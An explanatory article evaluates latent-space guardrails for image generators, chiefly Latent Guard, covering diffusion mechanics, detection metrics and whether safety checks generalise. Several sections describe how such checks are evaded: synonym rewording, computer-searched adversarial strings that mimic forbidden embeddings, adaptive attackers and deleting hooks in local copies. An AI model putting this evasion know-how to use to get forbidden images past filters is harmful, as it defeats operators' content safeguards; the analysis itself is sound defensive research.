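# Latent-space guardrails for image generators, and whether their safety checks generalise

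## How an image generator works and where a safety check can read it

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Companies that offer one to the public usually forbid some kinds of images, such as pornography, gore or certain copyrighted characters. To enforce the ban, they ordinarily check the prompt or the finished picture. A latent-space guardrail instead reads or changes the arrays of numbers that the generator computes while turning the prompt into a picture. These numbers are called "latent", meaning hidden, because users never see them.

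Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) proposed an early latent-space guardrail, *Latent Guard*, which compares the generator's own encoding of the prompt with a list of forbidden concepts. Later guardrails also read the half-finished picture. Their developers claim that these guardrails catch forbidden content however a user words the request, with little extra computation and before the picture is finished. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of how the generator works, because a check can detect only what the generator has computed by the point where the check reads it.

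### From prompt to picture

Most current generators are latent diffusion models, which *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced to reduce computation. Suppose a user types "a lighthouse at dusk, in watercolour".

The prompt goes first to the text encoder, a neural network already trained on language. It splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs one vector (a list of numbers) for each. Together these vectors form the prompt embedding. The encoder processes the whole sentence at once, so the vector for "dusk" also contains some information about the lighthouse. In recent generators, the text encoder can be a large language model. For example, one of the five open generators tested in *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) uses the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B.

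Diffusion in pixel space takes a lot of compute, so developers first train an autoencoder, a pair of networks. One compresses pictures into a smaller grid, called the image latent, and the other, the decoder, expands the grid back into pixels. If the autoencoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions, a sixty-fourth as many, with a few numbers at each. For the lighthouse, the generator starts by filling such a grid with random numbers, which are pure noise. A second large network, the denoiser, then estimates how much of the grid is noise, and an update rule removes part of that noise. The generator repeats this step, commonly fifty times in research, while a fast model such as Z-Image-Turbo takes nine steps. The decoder then turns the clean latent into pixels in a single pass.

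The words reach the picture through cross-attention, a type of layer inside the denoiser:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The denoiser computes $Q$ from the current picture, with one row per grid position, and $K$ and $V$ from the prompt embedding, with one row per token. The rows of $Q$ and $K$ have length $d$. The product $QK^{\top}$ gives a score for every pair of position and token. The softmax turns each position's scores into weights that add up to one, and the position receives the weighted average of the token vectors in $V$. A position near the top of the lighthouse picture might give most of its weight to "dusk", and one in the middle to "lighthouse". *From Noise to Nuance* (2024) describes the result as a soft alignment between parts of the prompt and regions of the image.

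Cross-attention alone tends to follow the prompt loosely. Generators therefore add classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. At every step the generator runs the denoiser on the same noisy latent with the prompt $c$ and with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and exaggerates the difference. In the form that *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) gives, the noise estimate becomes

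$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing)+s\,\big[\epsilon(z_t,c)-\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing)\big]$$

where $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, $\epsilon$ is the denoiser's output and $s$ is the guidance scale (Ho and Salimans write it as $1+w$). A scale of 1 gives back the plain estimate for the prompt. Larger scales buy fidelity at the expense of variety. One network can do both jobs because its developers blank out the caption on a random share of the training examples. For a safety check the bracket is the interesting part. Both runs start from the same noise, so their difference isolates what the prompt contributes at that step, and the generator has computed it anyway.

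A third formula makes it possible to look ahead. During training, developers produce noisy latents by mixing a clean latent $z_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ in known proportions, $z_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\alpha_t$ is close to 0 for almost pure noise and close to 1 for an almost clean latent. Since the denoiser supplies an estimate of the noise, one can solve for the clean latent at any step, as Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, do for images:

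$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon(z_t,c)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

This one-step clean estimate needs no further run of the denoiser. It is rough at first because the formula multiplies any error in the noise estimate by $\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, which is about 10 when $\alpha_t$ is 0.01 and falls to 1 when $\alpha_t$ reaches 0.5. Many newer generators use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity $v$ from noise towards the clean latent. The estimate is then $x_t+(1-t)v$, with $t$ running from 0 (noise) to 1 (clean). Wang and colleagues decoded this estimate for one sample from Z-Image-Turbo. The scene was recognisable by the third or fourth of nine steps, when the latent still looked like noise.

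### Three things called "latent space"

Papers on these guardrails use the phrase "latent space" for three different sets of numbers. In Latent Guard, it means a space that a small added network derives from the prompt embedding. InGuard's "latent-space" detector reads the one-step estimate of the image latent. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reads the denoiser's internal activations, the values that pass between its layers while it computes a noise estimate. A result about one of these spaces is not evidence about another, because they differ in shape, content and what is still undecided about the image when a check reads them.

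| Where the check reads | What the numbers describe | What is still open | Computation spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt embedding | The request, in the form the generator will use | The whole picture | One pass of the text encoder |
| Denoiser's internal activations | The forming picture and its response to the prompt | Detail, and early on much of the layout | The denoising steps so far |
| Image latent or one-step estimate | The picture so far, compressed | The same | The denoising steps so far |
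| Finished pixels | The picture | Nothing | All of it |

A check on the prompt embedding evaluates the user's request, which is an imperfect guide to what the generator will draw. Wang and colleagues gave the same pornographic prompts to five generators and had an automated judge label the results. HunyuanImage-2.1 produced unsafe pictures for 76.92% of the prompts and FLUX.2-klein for 30.50%. Harmless prompts also occasionally produced unsafe pictures, in at most 3.2% of cases for any type of harmless prompt.

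Checks that read the image while it forms have better evidence, but some denoising steps must run first. Li and colleagues timed five generators on one graphics card, with a check after step 15 of 50. Stable Diffusion 1.4 took 0.79 seconds to reach an early stop and 2.67 seconds to finish a picture, while Z-Image took 23.5 and 62.4 seconds. Across the five generators, an early stop took between 28% and 39% of the time needed for a full picture. This saves time only on requests that the check stops. If one request in a hundred is unsafe, cutting its generation time by 70% reduces the service's total by less than 1%. Early stopping therefore saves little for a service with mostly well-behaved users, and more for a service under attack.

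### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A check gives each request a score, and the service blocks any request that scores at or above a threshold the operator chooses. For example, four unsafe requests might score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless ones 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.5, the check flags three of the four unsafe requests, a detection rate (or true-positive rate) of 75%. It also flags one of the five harmless requests, a false-alarm rate (or false-positive rate) of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises the detection rate to 100% and the false-alarm rate to 40%. Because moving the threshold far enough can make either rate look perfect, both are needed to judge a check.

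The AUC (area under the curve, often written AUROC) measures how well the scores separate unsafe requests from harmless ones, without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random unsafe request scores above a random harmless one. The nine requests make 20 such pairs, and the unsafe request scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Some papers also report precision, accuracy and the F1 score. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are unsafe (three of four at the 0.5 threshold), accuracy is the share of all requests that the check sorts correctly (seven of nine), and the F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate (0.75). All three depend on the mix of safe and unsafe requests in the test. On a set that is half unsafe, a check that flags everything gets an F1 score of 0.67, even though it does not distinguish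 safe requests from unsafe ones.

Detection rates can be compared fairly when the checks have the same false-alarm rate. Li and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that at most 15 of 300 harmless prompts (5%) triggered it, then compared detection rates. They chose the thresholds using the same 300 prompts on which they report the false-alarm rate. A live service has to set its threshold beforehand, using other prompts, so its false-alarm rate may differ. Even a 5% rate can block many harmless requests when unsafe ones are rare. If 100 of 10,000 requests are unsafe, a check with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate stops 95 unsafe requests and 495 harmless ones.

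### The ordinary safeguards

The simplest safeguard is a word list. Liu and colleagues report that Midjourney, a commercial generator, blocks prompts that contain certain words. A word list needs almost no resources and anyone can extend it, but users can get past it by describing the forbidden thing in other words, and it also blocks harmless prompts that contain a listed word.

Text classifiers score the prompt as a whole. The large language models that can do this well are expensive to run on every request, and small ones vary widely in quality. At a 5% false-alarm rate, one public classifier that Li and colleagues tested caught between 11% and 46% of the unsafe prompts, depending on the collection. A compact classifier in the InGuard experiments did far better, grading the sexual content of prompts correctly 90.67% of the time with a false-alarm rate of 8.01%, though its training and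 test prompts were produced by the same procedure. Both kinds are vulnerable because they read the text, while the generator produces the image from the embedding. An attacker can search by computer for a string that looks innocuous but that the text encoder maps close to a forbidden request.

Classifiers on the finished image avoid that problem because they check the picture itself. The software library diffusers, which many people use to run open generators, applies one to the images it produces. But by then the service has already done all the computation for the picture. The safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion looks for sexual content, so an operator who also wants to stop gore needs another classifier or more training. Moving such a classifier earlier in the process does not work without retraining. In *FlowGuard*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested Falconsai, a widely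 used classifier, on rough pictures decoded at step 20 of 50. Its reported scores on all nine generators were the same as if it had flagged every picture.

Ordinary filters are still a strong baseline when an operator combines them and trains them for the job. On a test set of 10,000 prompts, many of which call for forbidden content, Wang and colleagues found that between 44% and 57% of requests ended safely with no guardrail. A text classifier and an image classifier together raised this to between 97% and 99%, counting a refusal as safe, and blocked about one harmless request in ten. That leaves little room for better detection, so a latent-space guardrail has to improve on these filters through fewer false alarms, less computation or better resistance to prompts that nobody anticipated.

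### Whom a guardrail can bind

All of this assumes a hosted service, where the operator runs the generator on its own computers and users can type prompts and receive pictures but cannot change the code. A guardrail does not restrict someone who downloads an open generator and runs it at home, because most of these guardrails are separate software attached to an unchanged model. Wang and colleagues, for instance, connect their detector through hooks in the generation program and leave the generator's parameters alone. This makes the guardrail easy to add, but also easy for anyone who controls the program to delete.

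When a hosted service runs an open generator, or one that uses a public text encoder, an attacker can test prompts on a private copy of the generator or encoder. The prompt-search methods that Liu and colleagues set out to defend against work this way, using the encoder's output as the signal to optimise. An attacker who also knows which check the service uses, called an adaptive attacker, can include the check in these tests.

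## The claim that a latent check catches meaning, and six ways it could generalise

Latent checks are the latent-space guardrails that only detect and block unsafe requests. The claim that they work however a user words the request, which Liu and colleagues extend to attacks on the text encoder, rests on three premises:

1. **Similarity.** Prompts with the same meaning get similar representations.
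2. **Bottleneck.** The prompt reaches the picture only through the representation, so a prompt that yields a forbidden picture must carry the forbidden concept there.
3. **Readability.** A small classifier, trained on a limited number of examples, can find the concept in the representation.

If all three are true, rewording a request cannot get it past the check. Suppose a service forbids pictures of dogs. "A spaniel asleep by the fire" gets past a word list that contains only "dog". But the generator can draw the spaniel only after the encoder has turned the phrase into numbers, and the check runs on those numbers. The same applies to strings that attackers find by computer search, because a string whose embedding closely matches a forbidden prompt's gets nearly the same score.

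### Similar vectors and the same meaning

Researchers usually compare two vectors $u$ and $v$ by computing the cosine of the angle between them, $u\cdot v/(\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)$. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Much of the evidence on whether this number reflects similarity in meaning comes from CLIP, a family of models trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses a CLIP text encoder.

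Paraphrasing can change CLIP's output a lot. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (Tran and Rossetto, 2025) used seven CLIP-type models to rank about a million video frames against each of 190 video-search queries. When a query was paraphrased or had synonyms swapped in, the new top-ranked frames overlapped little with the old ones. Shuffling the words changed the rankings less than dropping some of them, which suggests that word order often has little effect on the vector. *VISLA Benchmark* (2024) shows that captions that share words can also get closer vectors than captions that share a meaning, especially when the captions describe where things are.

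Ranking a million frames is a hard test, though, because many fit a query almost equally well and a small change in the vector reorders them. A safety check only has to keep both wordings on the same side of one boundary.

Negation causes more trouble. CLIP gives "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass" nearly the same vector, so a check based on similarity might block a request for a street with no dogs. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) contains a proof that no arrangement of the vectors fully solves this. Suppose that the picture vectors $i(v)$ of all concepts spread out evenly, so that they sum to zero. The text vector $t$ for "not a chair" should lie close to pictures of everything else and far from pictures of chairs, which means that it should maximise

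$$t\cdot\Big(\sum_{v\neq\text{chair}} i(v)-i(\text{chair})\Big)=-2\,t\cdot i(\text{chair})$$

The best vector for "not a chair" is the exact opposite of the vector for "chair". But this makes "not a chair" and "not a penguin" only as similar to each other as "chair" and "penguin" are. They should be more similar, because almost everything in the world is neither a chair nor a penguin.

The proof concerns only comparison by similarity in one shared space, and a check can use the same vectors in other ways. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, used a language model to negate 4,000 captions, then trained a linear classifier on vectors from inside CLIP's text encoder to distinguish the negated captions from the originals. It was right at least 99% of the time on captions held back from training, for all three encoders they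 tried. So the vectors contain the distinction, even though comparing them by similarity doesn't reveal it. The task was easy, since the classifier only had to detect that a caption contained a negation, not identify which object it negated. The classifier also did best on the encoder's middle layers, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes the prompt embedding from the last layer.

Latent Guard relies on the same idea. Liu and colleagues found safe and unsafe prompts mixed together in CLIP's own space, and trained a small added network to separate them. The similarity premise therefore fails for the raw encoder. The claim can still hold, because prompts with the same meaning need only share some feature that a classifier can find, but it then depends more on the readability premise.

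### What the embedding settles about the picture

In symbols, a generator computes a picture

$$x=G_\theta\big(E(p),\,r\big)$$

where $p$ is the prompt, $E(p)$ its embedding, $r$ the random noise that generation starts from (fixed by a number called the seed) and $\theta$ the trained parameters of the generator. The bottleneck premise is right that the prompt has no other way in. But $r$ and $\theta$ also shape the picture, so a forbidden picture does not prove that the embedding carried the forbidden concept.

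Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, measured how much the parameters matter. They trained one generator design on image collections in which between 0% and 9.6% of the pictures were unsafe, then gave every model the same 10,000 prompts, 90% of them meant to draw out unsafe content. The share of generated pictures that were unsafe rose from 16.6% to 26.4%. All the models used the same text encoder, which training left unchanged, so their prompt embeddings were identical. A check on the embedding would have given every model the same scores.

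The seed can also affect what appears in the image. For "a family picnic in the park", there may be a dog on the blanket with one seed but not another, although the embedding is the same.

A defender of prompt checks can answer that the embedding still settles the risk, even if it does not settle the picture. For a given generator, the chance that an embedding $e$ leads to a forbidden picture depends on $e$ alone:

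$$u(e)=\Pr_r\big[\,G_\theta(e,r)\ \text{is forbidden}\,\big]$$

A good check would estimate $u(e)$ and block the prompt when it is high, but it would still make errors. If $u(e)$ is 0.25, blocking the prompt prevents three acceptable pictures for every forbidden one, and accepting it makes one picture in four forbidden. Retraining the generator also changes the function. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their cleanest model on about 3,000 attractive pictures, all of which four safety classifiers had judged safe, and its share of unsafe pictures rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. A prompt check calibrated before the fine-tuning would have missed the change.

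The problem is small for ordinary requests. A classifier judged about 1% of pictures from safe prompts to be unsafe, whatever the training data, and Friedrich and colleagues attribute even those results to its errors. In-generation checks avoid more of the problem because they assess each picture as it forms. For instance, the score in Li and colleagues' detector depends on the seed as well as the prompt.

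A check may miss a concept that the full embedding carries because it reads too little of the embedding. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) classifies only the vector at the marker that ends the prompt, while the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.4 receives 77 vectors of 768 numbers each. The paper defends this choice by showing that, in every prompt measured, the end marker gathers information from the other tokens more strongly than any other position does. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each position in CLIP's text encoder draws only on itself and earlier positions, which favours the end. The end vector may also draw on every word without keeping what each one contributed. For "a dog asleep under a table in a crowded library", it could mostly describe the library while the denoiser still receives the vector for "dog". A developer can close this gap by reading all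 the token vectors, as Latent Guard does, though this makes the check slightly larger.

### What a small classifier learns

Li and colleagues' method depends on the strongest form of the readability premise. They fit each detector on 144 examples of a concept and 256 harmless examples, with no attacks among them. The detector compresses the denoiser's activations to 128 numbers and uses a weighted sum of these as its score. If so few examples are enough, the concept must be easy to read from the activations. But the detector may instead have learned a pattern that happens to occur in those 400 examples.

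In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on language models' internal vectors to recognise malicious requests. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the same collections, but caught only 0% to 43% of the malicious requests in two unfamiliar collections. The researchers then made malicious requests harmless while keeping their phrasing, for example by changing a question about making a bomb to one about making bread. The classifiers still labelled most of the harmless versions malicious. Most of these errors disappeared when the researchers rephrased the harmless versions, so the classifiers had been relying heavily on phrasing. This is only evidence by analogy for image generators, because their activations also reflect the picture being formed, but their checks are trained in much the same way.

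Some guardrails are trained on data that a classifier could do well on by learning style alone. Qi and colleagues took their 9,275 harmless prompts from a collection of web captions and their 10,585 hostile ones from two collections of attacks. One of their example hostile prompts credits an artist and a website for digital art, and another is a jumble of word fragments. Neither resembles a web caption. However, some of the harmless prompts contain sensitive words used innocently, such as one about bridesmaids' dresses in "nude tones", so a classifier is less likely to rely simply on vocabulary.

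The best remedy is to train on pairs of prompts that differ only in the forbidden concept. Liu and colleagues had a language model write prompts such as "a man gets murdered" and then remove the concept, giving "a man gets kissed". The classifier can't tell the two apart by style or subject. When they trained without the safe half of each pair, the AUC on synonyms fell most of the way to chance. Pairs don't remove every accidental pattern, however, because the same language model wrote both halves and the training data includes no prompts written by people.

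Even a classifier that scores well may rely on a feature that the generator does not need in order to produce unsafe pictures. Friedrich and colleagues removed the direction they associated with unsafe content from the prompt embedding before generation, but the share of unsafe pictures did not fall (15.6% before, 16.8% after). In principle, a prompt could therefore lack the feature and still produce an unsafe picture. It is less clear whether an attacker can find such a prompt, because an attacker chooses words and cannot edit the embedding directly.

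### Six meanings of "generalise"

Papers on latent checks use "generalise" to mean at least six different things. The table continues the example of a service that forbids pictures of dogs.

| Generalising to | What is new to the check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rewordings | The words for a concept in the training data | "A spaniel asleep by the fire" instead of "a dog asleep by the fire" |
| Unseen concepts | A concept absent from the training data | *Listed:* the service bans rabbits too, and adds "rabbit" to its concept list. *Unlisted:* the service bans all pets, and a user asks for a hamster, which nobody listed |
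| New sources | The people or programs that write the prompts, and their style | "dog, beach, golden hour, 35mm, highly detailed", after training on full sentences |
| Fixed collections of adversarial prompts | Strings that somebody crafted beforehand, without using this check | A published file of odd strings that make a generator draw dogs |
| Adaptive attackers | Prompts that somebody designs against this very check | A user alters a prompt until the generator draws a dog and the check lets it pass |
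| Other generators | The model that produces the numbers | An operator attaches a check built for Stable Diffusion 1.4 to Z-Image |

Success in one row is weak evidence of success in the others, because each test changes something different. In Liu and colleagues' synonym test, a language model replaces the forbidden word and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. A check can pass this test and still fail on a prompt written as a string of tags.

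The check receives the name of each listed concept and only has to compare the prompt with it, but to catch an unlisted concept it has to extend a category such as "pets" to a member it has no example of. Liu and colleagues tested Latent Guard on 145 concepts that no training prompt was built around, but they put all 145 on the list for the test. In another experiment, accuracy fell when they shortened the list.

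A fixed collection of adversarial prompts can be easier to catch than ordinary synonyms. Liu and colleagues made theirs by searching for text that the encoder maps to the same point as the original forbidden prompt, so a check that reads the embedding receives almost the same numbers as before. A synonym can map to a very different point. Catching these strings is also weak evidence that a check would stop an adaptive attacker, who would search for text that still produces the picture but lowers the check's score. However, a check that could stop every adaptive attacker would also stop the fixed collections, for the same concepts and generator, because such an attacker can use any published prompt.

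Claims about other generators often concern the training procedure rather than the trained check. Li and colleagues used one procedure on five generators, but fitted a separate detector for each generator and each concept. Qi and colleagues report that the end marker behaves similarly in three text encoders, which gives reason to expect their training procedure to work again. Neither finding shows that an operator can move a finished detector to a new model. The vectors may differ in length, and even if they don't, the same position may represent something else. A detector can be moved between models that share a text encoder, but the move is not necessarily safe, since the models that Friedrich and colleagues trained differed in their unsafe output even though their embeddings were the same.

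Each row also needs its own false-alarm rate, measured on harmless prompts of the same kind. For rewordings of "dog", these could include prompts for a hot-dog stand and a portrait of a wolf. For new sources, they could include lists of tags.

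## Latent Guard, a list of forbidden concepts checked in the prompt embedding

Latent Guard checks prompts against an operator's list of forbidden concepts, comparing vectors rather than spellings. For each concept, it estimates whether the prompt contains it. Liu and colleagues preferred this design to a classifier that sorts prompts directly into safe and unsafe, which needs a large labelled collection and retraining whenever the rules change. With Latent Guard, an operator who wants to block a new president's name after an election, for instance, can add it to the list without retraining the model.

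The method was presented in 2024 at ECCV, a computer-vision conference, and its results reflect the models in use then. The check reads the CLIP text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the paper compares it with a language model of seven billion parameters.

### Training prompts in pairs

The language model Mixtral 8x7B wrote the training data. It first proposed concepts by extending short lists of examples for categories such as hate and violence. For each concept, it then wrote captions of at most 20 words that had to contain the exact concept word. Finally, it rewrote each caption to make it safe, for example changing "Strangulation marks encircle the person's neck" to "Necklace of flowers encircles the person's neck".

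The paper describes this last step as removing the concept and leaving the rest of the text alone. However, in the instruction printed in the supplement, Liu and colleagues asked the model for "a very positive statement" and allowed it to reverse the meaning of the original. The two texts in a pair therefore often differ in mood as well as in the concept, and a network could learn to tell them apart partly by how cheerful they are. The procedure does not produce grim but permitted captions, such as ones about a funeral or a field hospital, which would penalise that shortcut.

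### Comparing a prompt with a concept

Latent Guard keeps the text encoder frozen during training and adds a small network after it. For one prompt $p$ and one concept $c$, the computation has four steps.

1. The encoder turns the concept and the prompt into token vectors, $z_c$ and $z_p$. The generator needs $z_p$ anyway, and the operator can prepare the concept's side in advance.
2. A cross-attention layer compares them. It uses the same formula as the cross-attention in the denoiser, but computes $Q$ from the concept, and $K$ and $V$ from the prompt. Each prompt token receives a weight that depends on its relevance to the concept. If the concept is "murder" and the prompt is "a man gets murdered", most of the weight should go to "murdered".
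3. The layer does this 16 times in parallel with different parameters and merges the results into one vector, $h_{p|c}$. A separate linear layer turns $z_c$ into a vector $h_c$ for the concept.
4. The check computes the cosine distance between the two, which is one minus their cosine.

The check blocks the prompt if any concept on the list $C$ is closer than a threshold $\gamma$:

$$\min_{c\in C}\; D_{\cos}\big(h_c,\;h_{p|c}\big)<\gamma$$

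The subscript $p|c$ indicates that the same prompt gets a different vector for each concept. With 578 concepts on the list, the added network processes the prompt 578 times. This adds little computation because the network is small, with 1.3 million parameters compared with 63 million in the text encoder. Liu and colleagues measured about one millisecond and 13 megabytes of memory for a list of that size, and at worst about 35 milliseconds in tests with up to 3,000 concepts.

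Because the check takes the minimum over all listed concepts, each added concept gives a harmless prompt another chance to fall below the threshold. At a fixed $\gamma$, a longer list can therefore raise the false-alarm rate but never lower it.

Training arranges the vectors with a contrastive loss, adapted from *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020). A contrastive loss pulls one chosen pair of vectors together and pushes others away. Each training step takes 64 different concepts, with one unsafe and one safe prompt for each. The concept's vector $h_c$ is the anchor. The vector $h_u$ of its unsafe prompt is the positive, which should end up close. The negatives, which should end up far away, are the 63 other unsafe prompts, the concept's own safe prompt and the 63 other safe prompts. With one positive, the loss for an anchor has the form

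$$\mathcal{L}_c=-\log\frac{\exp(h_c\cdot h_u/\tau)}{\exp(h_c\cdot h_u/\tau)+\sum_{n}\exp(h_c\cdot h_n/\tau)}$$

where the sum runs over the 127 negatives and the temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the loss concentrates on the nearest ones. The loss is small when the unsafe prompt is much closer to the concept than any negative is. Training took 1,000 steps, or about two passes through the data, and half an hour on one graphics card.

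In the paper's formula for the loss, the network seems to compute each prompt's vector with that prompt's own concept. If so, a concept's own safe prompt is the only negative that is processed for that concept but lacks it. A deployed check compares concepts with prompts of this kind hundreds of times for every harmless request.

### An example with invented distances

Suppose that a service lists three concepts, "dog", "rabbit" and "snake", and sets $\gamma$ to 0.40. The distances below are invented.

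| Prompt | dog | rabbit | snake | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spaniel asleep by the fire | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.90 | Block |
| A lighthouse at dusk | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.91 | Accept |
| A hot-dog stand in the rain | 0.36 | 0.88 | 0.94 | Block, a false alarm |
| A hamster in a wheel | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.86 | Accept |

To ban hamsters too, the operator can add "hamster" to the list. The last prompt might then have a distance of 0.12 in the new column and be blocked, while the other columns stay the same. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.50 would also block it, because a hamster is fairly close to a rabbit, but it would also block prompts less similar to dogs and snakes. Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.30 would allow the hot-dog stand prompt, but also any prompt about real dogs with a distance between 0.30 and 0.40. Latent Guard has one threshold for the whole list, so the operator can't make the check stricter for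 snakes than for dogs.

### Results on CoPro

Liu and colleagues' dataset, CoPro (short for "Concepts and Prompts"), has 723 concepts and 226,104 prompts, made up of unsafe, safe, synonym and adversarial versions of 56,526 captions. They trained Latent Guard on 578 of the concepts and held out the other 145. The training data consisted of 32,528 pairs in which the unsafe caption names its concept outright.

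They then ran three tests on each group of concepts. In the explicit test, the unsafe captions contain the concept word. In the synonym test, a language model has replaced that word with a synonym, changing "strangulation marks" to "choking marks", for example. In the adversarial test, a string found by computer search replaces the word. All three tests use the same safe captions. The concept list held the 578 training concepts for the first group and the 145 held-out concepts for the second.

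The methods compared with Latent Guard included a word list of the same concepts and BERTScore, which measures the similarity of two texts with a pretrained language encoder. The researchers also asked a language model, WizardLM-7B-Uncensored, whether each prompt was unsafe.

| Test | Latent Guard, accuracy | Word list, accuracy | Language model, accuracy | Latent Guard, AUC | BERTScore, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
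| Training concepts, explicit | 0.868 | 0.805 | 0.747 | 0.985 | 0.783 |
| Training concepts, synonym | 0.828 | 0.549 | 0.764 | 0.914 | 0.591 |
| Training concepts, adversarial | 0.829 | 0.587 | 0.867 | 0.908 | 0.481 |
| Held-out concepts, explicit | 0.867 | 0.895 | 0.746 | 0.944 | 0.832 |
| Held-out concepts, synonym | 0.824 | 0.482 | 0.757 | 0.913 | 0.622 |
| Held-out concepts, adversarial | 0.819 | 0.494 | 0.862 | 0.915 | 0.556 |

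The synonym rows are the best evidence for Latent Guard. On synonyms, the word list performs close to chance, as expected, while Latent Guard's accuracy is only about four points lower than on the explicit test. Latent Guard also does nearly as well on held-out concepts as on training concepts, which supports the claim that an operator can extend the list without retraining. However, the held-out concepts are fairly similar to the training concepts. Mixtral produced both sets with the same instruction, and the held-out list includes "oppression" and "genocide", which are closely related to "fascism" and "nazism" in the training list.

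On explicit prompts about held-out concepts, the word list scored 0.895 and Latent Guard scored 0.867. The test favours the word list because Mixtral was instructed to use the exact word, which is on the list. Even so, an operator who only needs to stop people from typing listed words gains nothing from Latent Guard's embedding check. The word list did worse on the training concepts, probably because that list is four times as long and matches more harmless captions by accident.

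The language model scored highest on both adversarial tests. It did better on adversarial strings than on plain unsafe captions, possibly because the strings look odd. It took 0.383 seconds per prompt, several hundred times as long as Latent Guard. Language models have improved a great deal since these tests.

Accuracy doesn't show the balance between misses and false alarms. The explicit test on training concepts is half safe and half unsafe, so an accuracy of 0.868 could mean a detection rate of 73.6% with no false alarms, or perfect detection with a false-alarm rate of 26.4%. Liu and colleagues report accuracy, AUC and the full curves, but not the two error rates at the threshold they used. That threshold also suits the explicit test poorly, because an AUC of 0.985 on an evenly split test guarantees that some threshold gives an accuracy of at least 0.91. They used a single threshold for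 all the CoPro tests, as a real service would have to, and this lowered accuracy on the explicit prompts, which are the easiest.

### What CoPro counts as unsafe

CoPro labels a caption unsafe if Mixtral wrote it around a listed concept, regardless of what the picture would show. One synonym example, written for the concept "scars", describes a girl proudly displaying her wounds after falling off her bike. Another describes a painting of a Victorian prostitute looking out of a window. The language model accepted the painting caption and Latent Guard blocked it, and the test counted only Latent Guard as correct.

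To check how often the captions lead to unsafe pictures, Liu and colleagues generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and ran two image classifiers on them. The classifiers flagged 23.2% of the images from explicit unsafe captions, compared with 36.3% for I2P and 47.1% for Unsafe Diffusion, two prompt collections from other researchers. The classifiers can err on generated images, but the gap is large. In *AlignGuard*, a later paper by much of the same team, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) attribute the gap to the limited ability of the language model that wrote CoPro. They rewrote the prompts for the same 723 concepts with a newer model, which raised the share of unsafe images from 23% to 43%.

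The CoPro scores therefore measure how well Latent Guard detects that a subject is present. Some detections scored as correct would be false alarms for an operator who wants to block harmful pictures but allow pictures of museum exhibits about genocide.

### Which parts of the method matter

The paired safe prompts matter most. When Liu and colleagues left them out of the loss, the AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.607 on synonyms of training concepts and from 0.908 to 0.587 on adversarial prompts. BERTScore, which was not trained for the task, reached 0.591 on the same synonyms, so almost all of Latent Guard's advantage on reworded prompts comes from the pairs. A developer who tested only on explicit prompts, which name the concept, would have missed most of the decline, because the AUC there fell only from 0.985 to 0.922.

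Cross-attention contributes less. Replacing it with a simpler layer gave almost the same AUC on explicit prompts (0.975) and synonyms (0.908), but only 0.818 on adversarial prompts. Using 16 attention computations instead of one raised the explicit AUC by about 0.01. It also made the nearest concept vector the right one 93.1% of the time, up from 87.4%, which helps an operator who wants to tell users why the service refused a request.

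The variety of training concepts also matters. With 75 concepts instead of 578, the AUC on explicit prompts fell to 0.864 for training concepts and 0.884 for held-out ones. The AUC on prompts using synonyms fell less, to 0.845 and 0.870.

Liu and colleagues also trained the network on a second text encoder, the OpenCLIP model in Stable Diffusion 2.1. Accuracy on the six tests was 2.5 to 4.5 points lower than with the first encoder. The procedure works on both encoders, but the network must be trained separately for each.

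### What the adversarial test measures

On their conference poster, Liu and colleagues call Latent Guard "resilient to rephrasing and adversarial attacks". The evidence on adversarial attacks is weaker than it sounds, because the adversarial strings copy the original prompts' embeddings. To make these strings, the researchers replaced each concept word with 20 tokens and ran 500 rounds of search. They excluded the 1,000 vocabulary words closest to the concept so that the search would not return a synonym.

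If the search had matched every token vector perfectly, Latent Guard would have computed the same distances as for the explicit prompts, and the AUC would have been 0.985. A perfect match is impossible in practice because 20 tokens replace a word or two, so the vectors no longer line up. The AUC dropped to 0.908 mostly because the copies differed from the originals.

The result still has some value. Attacks of this type get past word lists, but copying an embedding is not enough to get past Latent Guard.

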